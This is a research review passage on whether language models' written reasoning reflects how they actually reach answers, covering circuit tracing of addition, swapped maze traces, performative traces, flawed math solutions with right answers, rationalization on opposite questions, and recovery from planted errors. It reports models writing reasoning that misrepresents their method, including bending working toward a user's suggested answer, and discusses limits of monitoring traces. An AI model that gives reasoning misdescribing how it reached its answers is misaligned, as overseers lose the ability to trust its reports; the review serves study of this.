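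One of their examples is the sum 36 + 59. The model correctly answered 95. When the researchers asked how it got that answer, it described the carrying method taught in school: 6 and 9 make 15, the 1 carries to the tens column, and 3, 5 and 1 make 9. But the researchers found that the model had computed the sum by a different method.

### How the model adds 36 and 59

The model adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates the sum, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a total near 92. The other uses only the last digits and finds that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a total ending in 5. The model then combines the two results to get 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

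Like the school method, the last-digit path relies on a memorized table of one-digit sums. But neither of the model's paths involves carrying. The model gets the tens digit from the estimate, not by adding a carried 1 to 8 tens to make 9, as students do.

A single artificial neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, which makes these paths harder to find. The researchers therefore trained a more readable substitute for part of the model. It consists of 30 million "features", each active only in certain contexts and often with a recognizable meaning. To learn what the features involved in this sum do, they plotted each one's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They then traced which features influenced which others between the question and the answer.

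The resulting map describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. The Anthropic team tested it by altering features in the original model. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98, which has the right tens digit but the wrong last digit.

The feature that combines a 6 with a 9 is also active outside ordinary sums. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicted the publication year, 1995, by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers swapped in a feature for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction became 1998. So the model hadn't simply memorized the answer to 36 + 59.

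The method doesn't explain how the model decides which earlier words to draw information from, and the substitute reproduces the original imperfectly. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then saw only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They can't rule out that something like carrying also happens in the part they couldn't see.

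Claude's explanation is a correct argument, unlike Newton's explanation of the dice, but it misdescribes how the model got the answer. The explanation also came after the answer, so it could not have helped produce that answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text and separately learned to add, and nothing in training required its explanations to match its method.

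The working a model writes before its answer can also be a rationalization. In another example, Claude had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, which it could not work out directly, and the user said they had got 4. The model divided 4 by 5 internally and then wrote 0.8 as the value of the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's suggestion, the written working changed to lead to the new number. On a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, the model did compute the square root of 64, and its result stayed at 8 whatever the user suggested.

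### Mazes with the wrong traces

Carrying is at least a correct way to add 36 and 59. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to write traces unrelated to the problem, and the models still solved it.

The researchers trained small models from scratch to find routes through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid, using 500,000 mazes for each model. They trained some models on mazes and correct routes alone. For others, each example also included a trace of A*, a standard search method that keeps extending whichever route looks most promising. The trace lists every cell the search considers and every cell it finishes with. A program can replay the trace line by line, and a single illegal move, such as entering a wall, makes the whole trace invalid.

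In a third version of the training data, the researchers shuffled the traces between problems, so each maze kept its own correct route but came with the record of a search through a different maze. They trained models on either mazes without loops or grids with randomly placed walls, and tested them on 1,000 mazes of each kind.

| Training mazes | Training traces | Solved, same kind of maze | Solved, cave-like mazes | Valid traces among correct answers (same kind of maze) |
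|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-like | None | 10.0% | 0.1% | – |
| Tree-like | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| Tree-like | Swapped | 83.3% | 11.7% | 0% |
| Random walls | Correct | 56.2% | 62.1% | 81.1% |
| Random walls | Swapped | 89.1% | 95.4% | 0% |

Even the models trained on correct traces sometimes gave a right answer with an invalid trace. This was more common on harder problems. In a separate experiment, a model solved 16.2% of the mazes that needed the longest searches, and nearly half of those correct answers had invalid traces.

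The models with swapped traces did as well or better, although they never wrote a valid trace. Luck can't explain a success rate of 83%, and recall can't explain 95% on a kind of maze absent from training. The models must have had some reliable way of finding routes that the traces didn't describe.

It is less clear why learning to write an irrelevant trace helped so much. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than correctness in traces. As they swapped a larger share of the traces, accuracy fell and then recovered. Alternatively, writing any long text may help by letting the model do more computation on the maze, regardless of the text's content. The experiment doesn't identify the calculation the model used to find the route.

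The researchers then trained the models further with an outcome reward. For the model trained on mazes with random walls and correct traces, accuracy rose from 56% to 89%, while the share of its correct answers that had valid traces fell from 81% to 43%. That share rose slightly for the tree-like mazes, so outcome rewards don't always make traces worse.

These models had about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of 944 symbols, and they were trained only on mazes. Their symbols had no meaning before training. A general-purpose model first learns from a great deal of human writing, so it strongly tends to use words in their ordinary senses. The researchers got largely consistent results from Qwen3 8B, a general-purpose model, but they warn that its unknown earlier training makes the comparison hard to interpret. They also had to supply the mismatched traces deliberately. So a trace can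 help without meaning what it appears to mean, but the experiments don't show how often this happens in models that learned from sensible text.

### When the answer settles before the trace ends

For large models, one can ask when in the trace the answer settles. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, with 671 billion and 120 billion parameters. They cut off traces at many points and tried to predict the model's final choice on four-option questions in three ways:

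- with a probe, a simple classifier that they had trained on the model's internal activations
- by making the model answer immediately
- by having a second model read the text so far and judge whether it had reached an answer

If the first two methods succeed long before the third, the model has an answer that its text doesn't yet reveal. The researchers call such text performative.

The results depended on how hard the questions were. On MMLU-Redux, a broad set of questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, and the second model caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. The researchers measured the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the second model's accuracy rose. For DeepSeek-R1 the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux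 and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its traces seem to have been partly performative even on hard questions.

In one example, DeepSeek-R1 answered a multiple-choice question about the meaning of "New World Order". Before the trace began, the probe gave over 90% confidence to one option. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all four options three times, but the probe's prediction did not change.

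Difficulty also depends on the model. On the same MMLU questions, the probe could generally predict the answer earlier for larger models in the DeepSeek-R1 family. A large model may be able to answer immediately a question that a small model must work through, so better models could produce more performative text on the same test.

Boppana and colleagues counted instances of backtracking, reconsideration and stated realizations in the text. These were less than half as common per step in responses where the probe's confidence stayed above 90% throughout. This is some evidence that part of the apparent deliberation reflected real uncertainty, but it doesn't support their stronger claim that such turns occur "almost exclusively" alongside large internal shifts. The timing of the turns also didn't consistently match that of the internal shifts.

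A probe can also find information that the model isn't using. The forced answers help here, because the model itself has to choose. But both methods predict the answer the model will give, which may be wrong, and a model can favor one of four options early without having worked out a solution.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found a similar pattern across a range of tasks. The answer often settled in a single step, well before the trace ended, and the remaining steps left its probability unchanged. Stopping at that step shortened traces by up to 55% with little effect on performance. A false step after the answer had settled would not harm it, which may be one reason why models can still answer correctly when researchers plant errors in their traces.

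### Where does the reasoning happen?

The position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) concludes that people should stop treating traces as thinking, and takes much of its evidence from *Beyond Semantics*. It argues that if models can write invalid traces even after learning only from valid ones, there is little reason to expect an outcome reward, which ignores the trace, to correct them.

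*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) proposes that researchers study reasoning mainly as a sequence of internal states and treat the trace as a partial report of them. Wang compares this view with two others: that the reasoning happens in the written text, and that only the amount of step-by-step computation matters.

In Wang's experiments, the best approach depended on the task. On school mathematics problems, preserving the relevant internal states and corrupting the trace worked better than the reverse, by 4.9 points. On questions that required facts from several documents, where Wang had made a written search plan part of the task, preserving the trace and corrupting the internal states worked better by 1.9 points. Extra computation worked best on harder mathematics. Wang therefore defends the internal view only as a default. That default is not strong, because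 the best approach led the second best by only 1.9 to 3.4 points on the tasks where one came out ahead.

Participants in the debate also contrast text and internal states too sharply. A model's internal states produce the trace, which then affects later states, so the trace can be one stage of the internal process. The strongest reply to the sceptics starts from this fact.

A model can do only a limited number of successive steps before it has to write something down and read it back. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) traces this limit to the model's fixed number of layers. A longer question gives each layer more to process but doesn't add layers.

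The researchers tested this on a task that amounts to tracking an object with 60 possible orientations through a list of rotations, where each result depends on the one before. Small models that wrote down every intermediate orientation were right every time, even with 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced the trace with filler, random symbols or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, close to the 1.7% expected from guessing. Without a trace, a model with two layers could follow about 8 rotations, one with four about 30, and one with eight about 110.

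General-purpose models also depended on their traces in mathematics. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, replacing the trace with filler lowered four models' accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. On the 2024 AIME, a harder contest, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points. Some of this loss may come from how unusual it is to answer straight after a page of filler. But that is less likely to explain most of the loss, because four different ways of removing the content gave broadly similar results.

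*What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from models that write no trace. Jev, which answers in a single pass, failed at the decisions that another model made by writing intermediate steps. Building similar one-pass models on a network trained to reason in writing did not help. The two versions with 4 billion parameters scored 87.2% and 87.4%, and the two with 9 billion both scored 90.1%.

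This evidence shows that the content of a trace can be necessary, but not that the trace is valid or faithful. He and colleagues state that their theorems don't require a trace to be faithful or readable. A model could write a correct intermediate number beside a wrong reason for it, and later steps could use only the number.

The swapped maze traces are harder to reconcile with this account, because a reader would find nothing in them about the maze being solved. The models may have done their step-by-step work while writing the route, which is itself a long series of moves. A fixed number of layers may also have been enough, because the mazes had a fixed size, whereas the theorems concern problems that keep growing.

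Whether a model could have reached a right answer without relying on its flawed trace therefore depends on how many successive steps the problem needs. The model may have done a short sum or answered a question of fact entirely internally. On a long calculation, a standard model must have written some of the needed results in its text, even if the surrounding argument is wrong.

How much a model can compute without writing out its steps depends on its design. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, propose measuring the longest calculation a model can perform without interpretable intermediate steps. According to Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a version of this measure has grown slowly in openly available models, but designs that feed internal states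 back into the model could increase it greatly.

In September 2026, Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI had used "recurrent depth", which runs information through the same layers repeatedly, in part of its forthcoming Astra model. Safety experts were alarmed. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4" (quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*). Sheffield and colleagues consider depth a good but imperfect proxy for how much unwritten reasoning a model can do. If future models can carry out long calculations entirely in internal states, the argument from limited depth will no longer show that their written steps contribute to their answers.

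## Invalid steps that arrive at the right answer in models' mathematics

The maze models wrote irrelevant traces because researchers had trained them on irrelevant traces. Models that solve ordinary mathematics problems also write flawed traces before right answers, though no one deliberately trained them to. Researchers call such a solution a false positive, because a program that checks only the final answer marks it correct.

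### Counting flawed solutions

In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had human annotators check solutions step by step. The researchers tested three general-purpose Llama models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and three Qwen models specialized in mathematics, with 1.5 to 72 billion. The problems came from high school competitions (MATH), the harder AIME contest and an olympiad-level collection called Omni-MATH. Annotators marked a solution with the right answer as a false positive if it skipped an essential step or contained faulty logic, a miscalculation or a misunderstanding of the problem, but they could ignore minor errors that didn't affect the answer.

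False positives occurred in every setting and made up a larger share of the right answers on harder problems. On AIME, the general-purpose models had a much higher rate than the mathematical ones. Even the smallest Qwen model did better than the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which more often skipped steps or made logical errors.

In one problem, a Qwen model had to find b in ∛2 = a + 1/(b + 1/(c + …)), where all the letters are positive whole numbers. It correctly showed that b is the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1, but miscalculated this sum as 3.31758 instead of 3.84732. Its answer, 3, was still right because both numbers have the same whole-number part. The same error would have led to a wrong value for c, which is the whole-number part of 1/0.84732, or 1. Using the model's figure, it would be the whole-number part of 1/0.31758, or 3.

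A Llama solution to an AIME problem is harder to explain. It contains a plan to count pairs of sets, derive a formula and simplify it, but none of that work, and then gives the correct answer, 245. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess would be right one time in a thousand.

However, Wang and colleagues drew up to 256 solutions to a problem, and 256 independent blind guesses would include the right answer about 23% of the time. This is a weakness of pass@N, a common measure that counts a problem as solved if any of N attempts has the right answer. Pass@N had a substantially higher false-positive rate than having a second model pick the best attempt. Drawing more solutions generally raised accuracy with both methods, but a gap always remained between the program's marks and the annotators'. The study didn't include models that write long traces before answering, which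 have since become standard.

### Six kinds of flaw

Yuan, Mang and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with an outcome reward and collected four solutions to each of 170 problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of ways a flawed solution can reach the right answer. Four annotators with training in advanced mathematics then checked every solution and revised the list.

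| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Dividing by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then asserting the rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle Steps | Writing the correct x = 1003 after several confused steps | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case the question needs | 18 |
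| Outcome irrelevance | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for x without its sign | 15 |

Human graders judged the traces flawed for 152 of this model's 403 right answers, or 38%. These flaws vary widely in seriousness. The largest group is mostly gaps, which a reader can often fill with a single line each, whereas repairing Kempe's method took mathematicians decades. Wang and colleagues' annotators might also have accepted some of the errors in the last row, so the two studies' rates are not comparable.

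### One solution, line by line

One of the problems uses a three-step process: reflect a point in the x-axis, move it up 2 units, then reflect it in the y-axis. Applying the process six times to an unknown point S₀ gives S₆ = (−7, −1), and the task is to find S₀.

Undoing one application means undoing all three steps in reverse order. The model chose the right steps and the right order, but it counted each step as a whole application.

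| Step | Result | The model's label | What the point really is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflect in the y-axis | (7, −1) | S₅ | Partway to S₅ |
| Move down 2 | (7, −3) | S₄ | Partway to S₅ |
| Reflect in the x-axis | (7, 3) | S₃ | S₅ |
| Reflect in the y-axis | (−7, 3) | S₂ | Partway to S₄ |
| Move down 2 | (−7, 1) | S₁ | Partway to S₄ |
| Reflect in the x-axis | (−7, −1) | S₀ | S₄ |

The model had found S₄, but S₄ and S₀ are the same point. Applying the map once sends (x, y) to (−x, 2 − y), and applying it again gives (x, y), so all the even-numbered points coincide. This fact does not appear in the trace.

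Yuan and colleagues call the right answer pure coincidence, but with this process the mislabelling works whenever the number of applications is a multiple of three, because a third of an even number is even and a third of an odd number is odd. It fails for every other number. If the question had given (−7, −1) as S₈, the same labels would have led to (7, −3), which is wrong. The model probably got its answer from these steps, since they lead exactly to what it wrote. If so, the answer was right by luck, and the trace was faithful despite being flawed, like that of the pupil who always cancels matching digits.

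### Are Miracle Steps recalled answers?

With a Miracle Step, the written steps don't lead to the answer. In one case, the model set up a wrong equation, solved it to get x = −827, and then wrote the correct value, x = 73, on the next line.

Yuan and colleagues suspected that the model had memorized the answer in training but could not construct an argument for it. To test this, they made the model answer without any working and collected up to 64 of its most likely answers to each question. The right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of samples, depending on the collection of problems. It was there for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63% for other false positives.

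The difference fits the recall explanation, but a model could pass this test without recalling the answer. Sixty-four tries will often include the right answer if it is a small whole number, and a model can do a short calculation internally without having seen the problem before. Even when its flawed trace contained no Miracle Step, the model could produce the right answer without written working in 63% of cases. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for recall is indirect because they could not search all the model's training data.

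The researchers also gave stronger models 32 problems that the small model had sometimes answered correctly but never by a sound argument. Annotators found flawed traces behind 4 of 29 right answers from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. These rates would be lower on ordinary problems, because the researchers picked problems that tend to get unsound solutions. o4-mini wrote so little working that annotators sometimes struggled to judge it.

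One of the 32 problems is to find how many pairs of positive numbers (a, b) satisfy (1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab. Claude found one pair by trial, tried others without success, and concluded that there was only one. The answer was right, but a proof has to rule out every other pair. The sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, so the left side is at least 2√(2a) × 4√b × 2√(2ab) = 32ab. The two sides are equal only when a = 1/2 and b = 1. If we change 32 to 33, infinitely many pairs work, but someone trying simple values would probably find none and might conclude that none exist.

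### Rewarding the working

Yuan and colleagues then trained the same base model with a rubric score in place of the outcome reward. Gemini wrote a ten-point rubric for each training problem, and a small model learned to score solutions against it.

Each trained model had 1,024 attempts at every problem in the 2024 AIME. Gemini judged at least one attempt both correct and sound on 26.7% of the problems after outcome training and 62.6% after rubric training. If only the final answer counts, the figures are about 58% and 84%. Blind guessing would score about 64% on this answer-only measure, which is a good reason not to rely on it.

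Miracle Steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50, and neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, probably because longer solutions leave more room for slips. On the problem about S₀, for example, the rubric-trained model proved that two applications of the process cancel out and deduced the answer correctly. It then checked its work and wrote S₃ as (7, 1) instead of (7, 3). The process would take (7, 1) to (−7, 1), but the model's next line has the correct point, (−7, −1). This looks like the silent error correction that Barez and colleagues describe. The correct point probably came from the model's earlier proof that all the even-numbered points are the same.

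The improvement looks smaller in the human labels than in the 71% figure. The outcome-trained model gave 251 sound solutions and 152 false positives, and the rubric-trained model gave 304 and 153. Rubric training produced more sound solutions but did not reduce the number of false positives. The counts of each error type also leave out solutions to which Gemini gave full marks, so they miss any flaws that the rubric did not catch. Gemini's grading was otherwise strict. It rejected 295 of the 304 solutions that people considered flawed, but also 93 of the 555 that they accepted.

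### The case for outcome rewards

Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that outcome rewards still favour correct reasoning. They assume that attempts with sound traces reach the right answer more often than attempts with flawed ones. The training they analyse compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem. Suppose half the attempts are sound, and that 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the flawed ones reach the right answer. The average reward is then 0.6, so sound attempts score 0.3 above it on average and flawed attempts 0.3 below. Training therefore moves the model towards the sound attempts without anyone checking the traces.

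Under one measure, a problem counts as solved only if at least one attempt has both a right answer and a sound trace, as judged by another model. On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored higher on this measure after outcome training than before, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. This is good evidence that outcome training does more than teach a model to guess well.

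The argument is weakest where the model doesn't need its written steps. If it can recall the answer or work it out internally, flawed attempts may also reach the right answer 90% of the time, and then the reward no longer favours sound traces. Something like this may have happened with the maze model whose correct answers had valid traces less often after outcome training.

### The same answer to opposite questions

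A trace can also look sound and still misrepresent how the model chose its answer. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for such cases by asking models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one place is south of another and then the reverse. The correct answer is yes to one question and no to the other, so a model that answers no to both is right once.

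Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to two opposite questions about the Ajay River in India and Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, it reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered no. Someone who read only that trace would have no reason to suspect it. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and again answered no, this time incorrectly. Out of 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

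The researchers put 4,834 such pairs to 15 models, ten times per question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points
- its answers to questions of that type leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points
- it did worse on the question whose right answer went against that lean

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
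|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, before instruction training | 3.25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking first | 0.04% |

Models that write a long trace first did best, although more thinking didn't always help. When the researchers raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking limit from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens (pieces of text), its rate went up slightly. It now invented reasons for a yes or a no on some questions it had previously declined to answer for lack of information.

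Arcuschin and colleagues interpret the pattern as post-hoc rationalization of a leaning towards yes or no. They acknowledge that rewording a question might instead change which facts the model recalls, and therefore its answer. To support their interpretation, they used probes and found that the model's internal state partly encodes the leaning before the trace begins, though the leaning does not necessarily determine the answer.

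They also studied hard mathematics problems and found what they call unfaithful illogical shortcuts. In these, the model reaches a correct answer by a clearly illogical step that the trace doesn't acknowledge, but it classifies the step as illogical when asked about it separately. The last condition is meant to separate these shortcuts from mistakes the model can't recognize. It doesn't show that the model recognized the flaw while writing, since people also spot sincere mistakes when they reread their work.

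### A reversed condition in an AI-written proof

AI research mathematics has produced at least one case that resembles the historical ones. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes a result about games in which two players share quantum entanglement but cannot communicate. If the players can't win one copy of the game with near certainty, their chance of winning n copies at once falls exponentially as n grows. An August 2026 note reports that the proof of one lemma in the collection states a condition backwards, although the lemma is true and a local change repairs the proof.

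The lemma appears to be one that Song restates and uses in *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games with Gap Exponent Three* (2026). Suppose the players win all the copies together with probability θ. By the lemma, there is a small set of copies such that, if the players win those, they win the remaining ones with an average probability of at least 1 − δ. To prove this, we build the set by repeatedly adding a copy that they would lose with probability greater than δ, given that they have won the copies already in the set. Each addition multiplies their chance of winning the whole set by less than 1 − δ. That chance can't fall below θ, so we must stop after at most log(1/θ)/δ additions. If we reversed the condition and added copies they were likely to win, the chance might hardly fall, and we would have no bound on the size of the set.

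Song used the lemma to prove a stronger bound, and Jain (2026) later proved essentially the same bound in a different way in *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games via Conditional Relative Entropy*. According to OpenAI, the model generated the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then formalized each argument in the proof assistant Lean. The slip may therefore have been introduced when the argument was written up, in which case it is weak evidence about how the model found the proof.

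## Models that answer correctly after errors are planted in their reasoning

When a model makes its own mistake, it is hard to tell whether its answer depended on that mistake. When researchers plant the mistake, they know which step is false and what answer it leads to. If the model still answers correctly, its answer must have come from something other than the false step.

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted errors in the reasoning of four open models. These were Qwen3-4B and three Llama and Qwen models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. All four write a thinking section, followed by an answer section that usually includes its own working.

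### Janet's eggs

In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. She uses 7 eggs and sells 9, so she makes $18 a day.

The experiment went as follows:

1. GPT-5 wrote the first lines of a solution and stopped right after an arithmetic error, in this case 3 + 4 = 6.
2. The researchers placed these lines at the start of the thinking section, and the 32-billion-parameter R1 model continued as if it had written them. It subtracted 6 from 16, multiplied the remaining 10 eggs by $2 and concluded that Janet makes $20.
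3. The model then wrote its answer section, where it worked through the problem again. This time it wrote 3 + 4 = 7 and 16 − 7 = 9, and answered $18.
4. A checking program compared both the $20 and the $18 with the correct answer.

The model never mentioned that its two results disagreed. Phan and colleagues call this hidden self-correction, but the answer section shows the full calculation behind the $18. The trace as a whole therefore contains a flawed argument followed by a sound one, and lacks only a sign that the second replaces the first.

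On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, the R1 models left the planted error uncorrected in their thinking section but still answered correctly in 55% to 78% of cases. On the harder MATH-500, they did so in 41% to 59%. They openly corrected the error in under 6% of the GSM8K cases.

Qwen3-4B openly corrected itself in 42.7% of cases on GSM8K and 81.9% on MATH-500. It less often answered correctly without an open correction, doing so in 20.1% of cases on GSM8K and 10.8% on MATH-500, although the paper's appendix gives the MATH-500 figure as 5.8%.

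Yee, Li and colleagues had already documented this behaviour in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), although Phan and colleagues believed that nobody had. Yee and Li's team altered numbers in the traces of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, and all three models sometimes recovered without mentioning the error. GPT-4 recovered most often when the correct number appeared earlier in the text, and least often when the wrong number appeared twice.

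Models of the same kind can acknowledge planted errors much more often. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, interrupted nine models partway through their own traces, on problems all nine could solve. The models nearly always recovered, often after writing something like "Wait, no, that's not quite right". When the researchers instead rewrote the earlier text in a more assertive style, the models expressed doubt about half as often as usual and their accuracy fell. GPT-5's short, confident openings may have had a similar effect on the R1 models.

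### Recall, or solving the problem again?

The models might have remembered the answers, since both problem sets are public. To test this, Phan and colleagues had GPT-5 write new versions of the GSM8K problems. For example, a problem about Janet's eggs became one about Carlos, who has 30 oranges, keeps 6, juices 8 and sells the rest for $1 each. The models recovered about as often or more often on the new problems, so they were not simply recalling answers. Phan and colleagues did not run this test on MATH-500.

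The models might also have ignored the thinking section and solved the problem again in the answer section. Phan and colleagues tried to rule this out by hiding the question, so that the model had only the flawed thinking section to work from, or by making the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". In another variant, they ended the thinking section right after the planted error. The table shows how often each model answered GSM8K problems correctly without having corrected the error in its thinking section.

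| Model | Original experiment | New problems | Question hidden | "Based on my thinking above" | Thinking ended at the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1% | 48.7% | 12.1% | 12.2% | 80.5% |
| R1, 8 billion | 55.1% | 68.5% | 41.4% | 31.6% | 67.3% |
| R1, 14 billion | 77.4% | 71.2% | 62.0% | 55.3% | 77.6% |
| R1, 32 billion | 74.0% | 71.6% | 66.8% | 62.6% | 80.1% |

Even with the question hidden, the model could solve the problem afresh, because the thinking section repeats most of the question. In the egg example, a reader could still learn that Janet has 16 eggs, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each, which is enough to work out $18. Recovery with the question hidden therefore shows that the model can use facts from a flawed thinking section, but not that it noticed the error while writing that section. A stricter test would also remove the 3 and the 4. If the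 model still arrived at 7, it could not have done so by redoing the sum from the text.

Forcing the answer to open with "Based on my thinking above" does not guarantee that the model follows its thinking either. After writing those words, the 32-billion-parameter model still calculated 3 + 4 = 7, which contradicts its thinking.

The last column is good evidence that these models can solve a problem in the answer section, since the thinking section in those cases contained only the first step or two. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) found that a similar R1 model with 7 billion parameters solved 87.6% of GSM8K problems without a thinking section and 92.3% with one. *AdaptThink* (2025) reports that this model did about as well without thinking as with it on relatively simple problems.

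A better test for a fresh solution is to make the model answer at once, with no room for new working. In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) did this after adding a different conclusion to the end of the thinking section. On graduate-level science questions, the 32-billion-parameter R1 model adopted an unsupported conclusion 40% of the time when it had to answer at once, but only 17% of the time when it could write an explanation first. So the working in the answer section can change the answer. Phan and colleagues' variants don't include this test. If the model had answered $20 when it had to answer at once, we would know the later working produced the $18.

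### A direction that increases correction

Phan and colleagues then looked for an internal difference between recovering from an error and answering normally. A model's activations at any point are a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a position in a space with many dimensions. For each of 1,000 questions, the researchers averaged the activations over the answer section of a normal run and of a run that recovered from a planted error, then subtracted the normal average from the other. The difference gives a direction in that space, which they call the critique vector. The words it makes more likely include "Wait", "however" and "wrongly".

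They then added the vector to a model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model was writing. On GSM8K problems with planted errors, Qwen3-4B normally got 77% right. Adding the vector raised this to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered it to just over 50%. Adding it also helped models find errors in other people's solutions, although it sometimes made them reject correct ones.

One problem asks how much money Bailey started with if she has $100 after receiving $5 a week for 8 weeks. The researchers planted the error 5 × 8 = 30, which makes the answer $70. When they prompted the 32-billion-parameter model to reconsider, it checked only that 70 + 30 = 100. With the vector added, it corrected 5 × 8 to 40 and changed its answer to $60.

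This is evidence that the direction affects correction, but it doesn't show when a model detects an error. Phan and colleagues write that the models detect the error silently in the thinking section, but the activations they use come from the answer section. By then the model may already have written 3 + 4 = 7 below its earlier 3 + 4 = 6, and the activations may reflect that contradiction.

The vector may also partly represent the presence of a planted error. A probe the researchers trained to tell recoveries from normal runs labelled 64% to 68% of failed recoveries as recoveries. They point out that this is close to the 50% expected from random guessing, but a probe that responded only to recovery should have labelled very few failures that way.

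### Predicting an error and causing a correction

Two months later, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) reported in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that internal signals can be used to predict errors but not to fix them. They trained a probe on activations from the end of a trace to predict whether the trace's answer was wrong. Given two traces from Qwen2.5-3B, one with a right answer and one with a wrong answer, the probe gave the wrong one the higher error score about 95% of the time. The model rated its own confidence at 4.87 out of 5 for right answers and 4.55 for wrong ones.

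In one trace, the problem involved a farmer whose 52 cows each give 5 litres of milk a day. To get the total for a week, the model multiplied the daily 260 litres by 30 instead of 7. The model rated its confidence at 5 out of 5, while the probe gave a 93% chance that the answer was wrong.

The researchers tried to use this signal in four ways, with these results:

- Subtracting the error direction while a model wrote changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 percentage points.
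- Choosing the attempt with the lowest error score out of 12 gave Qwen2.5-3B an accuracy of 62%. Taking the most common answer gave 75%.
- Asking the same model to revise every solution lowered its accuracy from 60% to 57%. Revising only the wrong ones raised it to 61%.
- Replacing its activations with those from a correct trace lowered accuracy from 65% to 35%. An equal mixture of the two lowered it to zero.

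Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", and compare it to a thermometer, which measures a fever but cannot cure it. On a task in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), for example, a probe recovered the correct value in 74% of the cases where the model had given the wrong one, so the right information was present but the model didn't use it.

However, the four failures don't show that the error signal has no effect. If the signal prompts a model to check its work, subtracting it would leave the error in place and could make correction less likely. Replacing activations is also a crude test, because activations carry much other information that the model needs to continue its sentence.

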